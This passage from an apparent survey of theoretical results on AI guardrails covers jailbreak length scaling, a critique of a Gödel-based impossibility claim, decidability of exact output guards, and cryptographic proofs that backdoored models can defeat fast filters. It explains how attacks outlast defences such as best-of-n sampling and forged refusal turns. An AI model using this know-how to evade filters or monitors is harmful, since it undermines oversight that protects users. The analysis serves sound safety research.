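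Some common defences only lengthen the attack. If the developer draws n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker's prompt needs about ln(n)/β more sentences. In the doubling example, picking the best of 1,000 answers means the attacker must add ten tokens. A system prompt with instructions to behave well lengthens the attack roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. An attacker who can forge the earlier assistant turns can leave the refusals out.

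Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. For agreeableness, β was about 20 per sentence, so each sentence multiplies the odds by roughly 500 million. Across their tests, β ranged from 5 to 20 and ln(1/α) from 18 to 30. With ε at 0.01, the formula then gives attacks of two to eight sentences. Prompts sampled from the badly behaved copy made the ordinary chat model behave badly after a few sentences, and the chat model's default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiments concerned disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous instructions.

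One objection is that real prompts have a maximum length. Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit could protect a model in theory, but it would have to be short. If every token doubles the odds, a limit of a million tokens helps only when α is below about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰.

The stronger objection concerns the second and third premises. Any model that samples without truncation gives every harmful text a positive probability, but that doesn't mean a long enough prompt can always raise that probability. Consider a model whose next sentence is harmful with a probability of one in a million, whatever came before it. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because it has no component that stays harmful. If it had a component that wrote harmful sentences at least half the time, the whole model would produce ten in a row with a probability of at least α/1,024. The actual probability is 10⁻⁶⁰, so α would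 have to be below about 10⁻⁵⁷, and the same argument with longer runs shows that α must be zero. Real chatbots do adapt to their prompts, which is why the theorem is a plausible account of many jailbreaks. But whether a given model has a harmful component with these properties has to be established for that model.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that, for the same reason, no finite set of guardrails withstands every prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced it in June as a proof that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules.

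The proof uses a later version of Gödel's theorem, by Gregory Chaitin, and runs as follows:

1. A policy blocks some set of prompts. The set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting harmless text in front of it.
2. Take the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. For any n this is true of infinitely many x, because there are only finitely many short programs.
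3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x, with n equal to a billion. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts one, and print that x.
4. If the checker and the search take a million bits, the program needs only about 30 more to write down n. It is then far shorter than a billion bits and yet prints x, which contradicts the statement that the checker accepted.

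So the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts. Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The truth that the checker misses concerns how far a computer can compress the prompt x, not whether x is harmful, and x comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" blocks an infinite set, and all four steps apply to it, but no prompt with that word gets past the filter. A program that refuses everything also satisfies every premise, and no prompt evades it.

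Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which read prompts of limited length. A million tokens take up about 32 million bits, and a program that simply contains a prompt and prints it is only slightly longer than the prompt. When n is a billion, the statement is therefore false of every prompt that fits. The proof treats the checker's failure to accept the statement as confirming the theorem, but a checker should not accept a false statement.

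To apply Gödel's result to guardrails, one would need to show that no program can determine harmfulness. Without that step, the proof rules out a checker that can certify the complexity of every prompt, but none of the four safety guarantees. Even if the stated conclusion held, it would mainly threaten the certain guarantee, since a prompt that evades a randomised system on some seeds may still have a tiny harm probability. NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The long record of successful jailbreaks is a good reason to follow this advice, whether or not the theorem applies.

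### Which harmful sets allow an exact filter

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) connects harm directly to computation. It defines a guard as a program that reads the prompt and the model's output and then blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

A set of texts is decidable if some program, given any text, always stops and correctly reports whether the text is in the set. For example, the set of texts that contain the letter q is decidable, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the set of computer programs that eventually stop running is not. Running a program answers the question only if the program stops, because one that is still running after a year could stop later.

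Amer and colleagues prove that if every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and seed, an exact guard exists if and only if the forbidden set is decidable. A program that decides the set can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to decide whether any text w is forbidden. One tries prompts and seeds in a fixed order until a pair produces w, which must happen eventually, and then uses the guard to check w.

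If the set of forbidden outputs is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many outputs, because a finite number of errors could be corrected with a list of exceptions. A guard that never lets a forbidden output through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

A forbidden set can be undecidable, and the set of harmful programs is an example. For any program M, one can write a second program that silently runs M and deletes a user's files if and only if M stops. A guard that blocked all destructive programs and no others could then determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The next table shows which of several policies are decidable.

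| What the policy forbids | Exact guard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can search for the phrases |
| Any set of outputs, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes, in principle | A finite list can hold the whole set |
| Harmful programs, if their text reveals how long they can run | Yes | The guard can run each one to the end |
| False statements about adding whole numbers | Yes | A known procedure decides them |
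| False statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No | Follows from Gödel's theorem |
| Programs that ever take a harmful action | No | Follows from Turing's theorem |
| Messages that lead a reader to harm, if the reader can carry out any program exactly | No | The message can contain such a program |

A monitor that watches a program run can succeed where a guard that reads its code fails. If the harmful actions are on a list, and the monitor sees every action and can stop it, the monitor can block any listed action, such as a deletion, when the program attempts it. This doesn't help when the harm is in text that the program outputs, because the monitor then has to judge whether the text is harmful.

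If the set of forbidden outputs is undecidable, even a guard that flips coins cannot keep both its chance of passing each forbidden output and its chance of blocking each permitted one below 1/2. If it could, another program could go through all the possible coin flips, calculate the more likely verdict and always be right, which is impossible for an undecidable set.

The main objection is that real models stop at some maximum length, so their outputs form a finite set, and every finite set is decidable. Amer and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that no single algorithm can construct the exact guards for all lengths. A finite guard may also be too large to be practical, since a list of all 100-token answers could have 10⁵⁰⁰ entries. But the theorem doesn't rule out a smaller exact guard for any particular product.

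The choice of harmful set matters as well. Many of the tests and certificates described earlier define harm by a judge model's verdict. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, the set is decidable, because running the judge determines whether a text is in it. The judge may be a poor measure of real harm, but that is a flaw in the definition, which the theorem doesn't address.

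### Filters weaker than the model

A finite list of 10⁵⁰⁰ entries is useless in practice, so the more pressing question is what a filter can do in a reasonable time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, answer it with tools from cryptography. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before a model does and rejects the dangerous ones. Their main result has four premises:

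- The filter runs much faster than the model. A developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model.
- The filter's makers can test the model on prompts of their choice, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings when it is in use.
- The filter accepts innocent prompts with high probability, and there are many different innocent prompts.
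- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel.

Under these premises, every ordinary model M has a counterpart M′ that answers nearly all innocent prompts exactly as M does. An attacker needs little computation to produce prompts that get harmful answers from M′. If M′ takes about t steps, no filter that takes fewer than about t^ε steps can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were 1/2 and the model took 10¹² steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million steps.

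The result implies that a filter passes adversarial prompts at nearly the same rate as innocent ones, so a filter that stops 99% of adversarial prompts must also refuse nearly 99% of innocent ones. This rules out a prompt-by-prompt guarantee with a small δ for any system that relies on such a filter to make an arbitrary model safe. An average guarantee over innocent prompts can still hold, because M′ behaves well on nearly all of them.

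Two variants cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters slower than the model. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key that the attacker and the filter both know, and the proof assumes public-key encryption.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that read the model's answers. Under the time-lock assumption, they prove that a model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The proof uses a definition of harm that is itself very hard to compute. As an example, they suggest a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that a filter on answers is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise,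 as with a plain recipe for a bomb.

The most serious objection is that M′ is a contrived model. The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, not that every model does. Ball and colleagues reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often become practical ones. In 2016, for example, a thief exploited what had seemed an artificial flaw in Ethereum programs and stole over $60 million. The reply is strongest for someone who buys or downloads a model from a source they don't trust, since ordinary tests would hardly distinguish M′ from M. A developer who trained the model and can inspect it is in a better position, and the theorem does not rule out filters that use the model's internals.

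The proof also relies on there being many possible innocent prompts. If a service accepts only ten fixed menu choices, a filter can check for those ten and reject everything else.

### Why some bounds can still hold for every prompt

The bounds for VALID and consensus sampling hold for every prompt, but they don't contradict any of these proofs, because both methods can abstain. A long prompt can bring out a harmful component in VALID's main model, but the guide model that Emde and colleagues add never receives the prompt, so the limit on each individual answer still holds. For consensus sampling, one end of Kalai and colleagues' scale is a program that always abstains, which has zero risk by definition.

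Masking forbidden tokens guarantees that a model never outputs a phrase from a banned list, one of the decidable cases that Amer and colleagues describe. They also show that a guard can be perfectly safe and still highly useful on average, even when the forbidden set is undecidable. For any fixed distribution of outputs, a finite list of permitted texts covers nearly all the permitted outputs people would receive. A guard that passes only those texts never lets a forbidden output through and rarely blocks a permitted one. In practice the list would be far too long, because each individual answer is so improbable, and no general method can compile it for an undecidable set.

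The program that refuses everything counts as safe only because p(x) measures harm in what the system writes. Amer and colleagues object that a refusal can withhold a warning or a remedy. If someone asks what to do after a child swallows bleach, a refusal could be the most harmful answer. A developer can account for this by adding such refusals to the harmful set, which already depends on the prompt. The program that refuses everything then has a harm probability of 1 on that question.

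How much this limits a guard depends on how the requirement is worded. If the guard has to pass any permitted output that someone might need, it has to pass all permitted outputs. If it also blocks every forbidden output, it is an exact guard, and no exact guard exists for an undecidable set when every string is a possible output. If the guard only has to pass at least one useful answer for each need, the theorem doesn't rule out a guard that does this and blocks every forbidden output.
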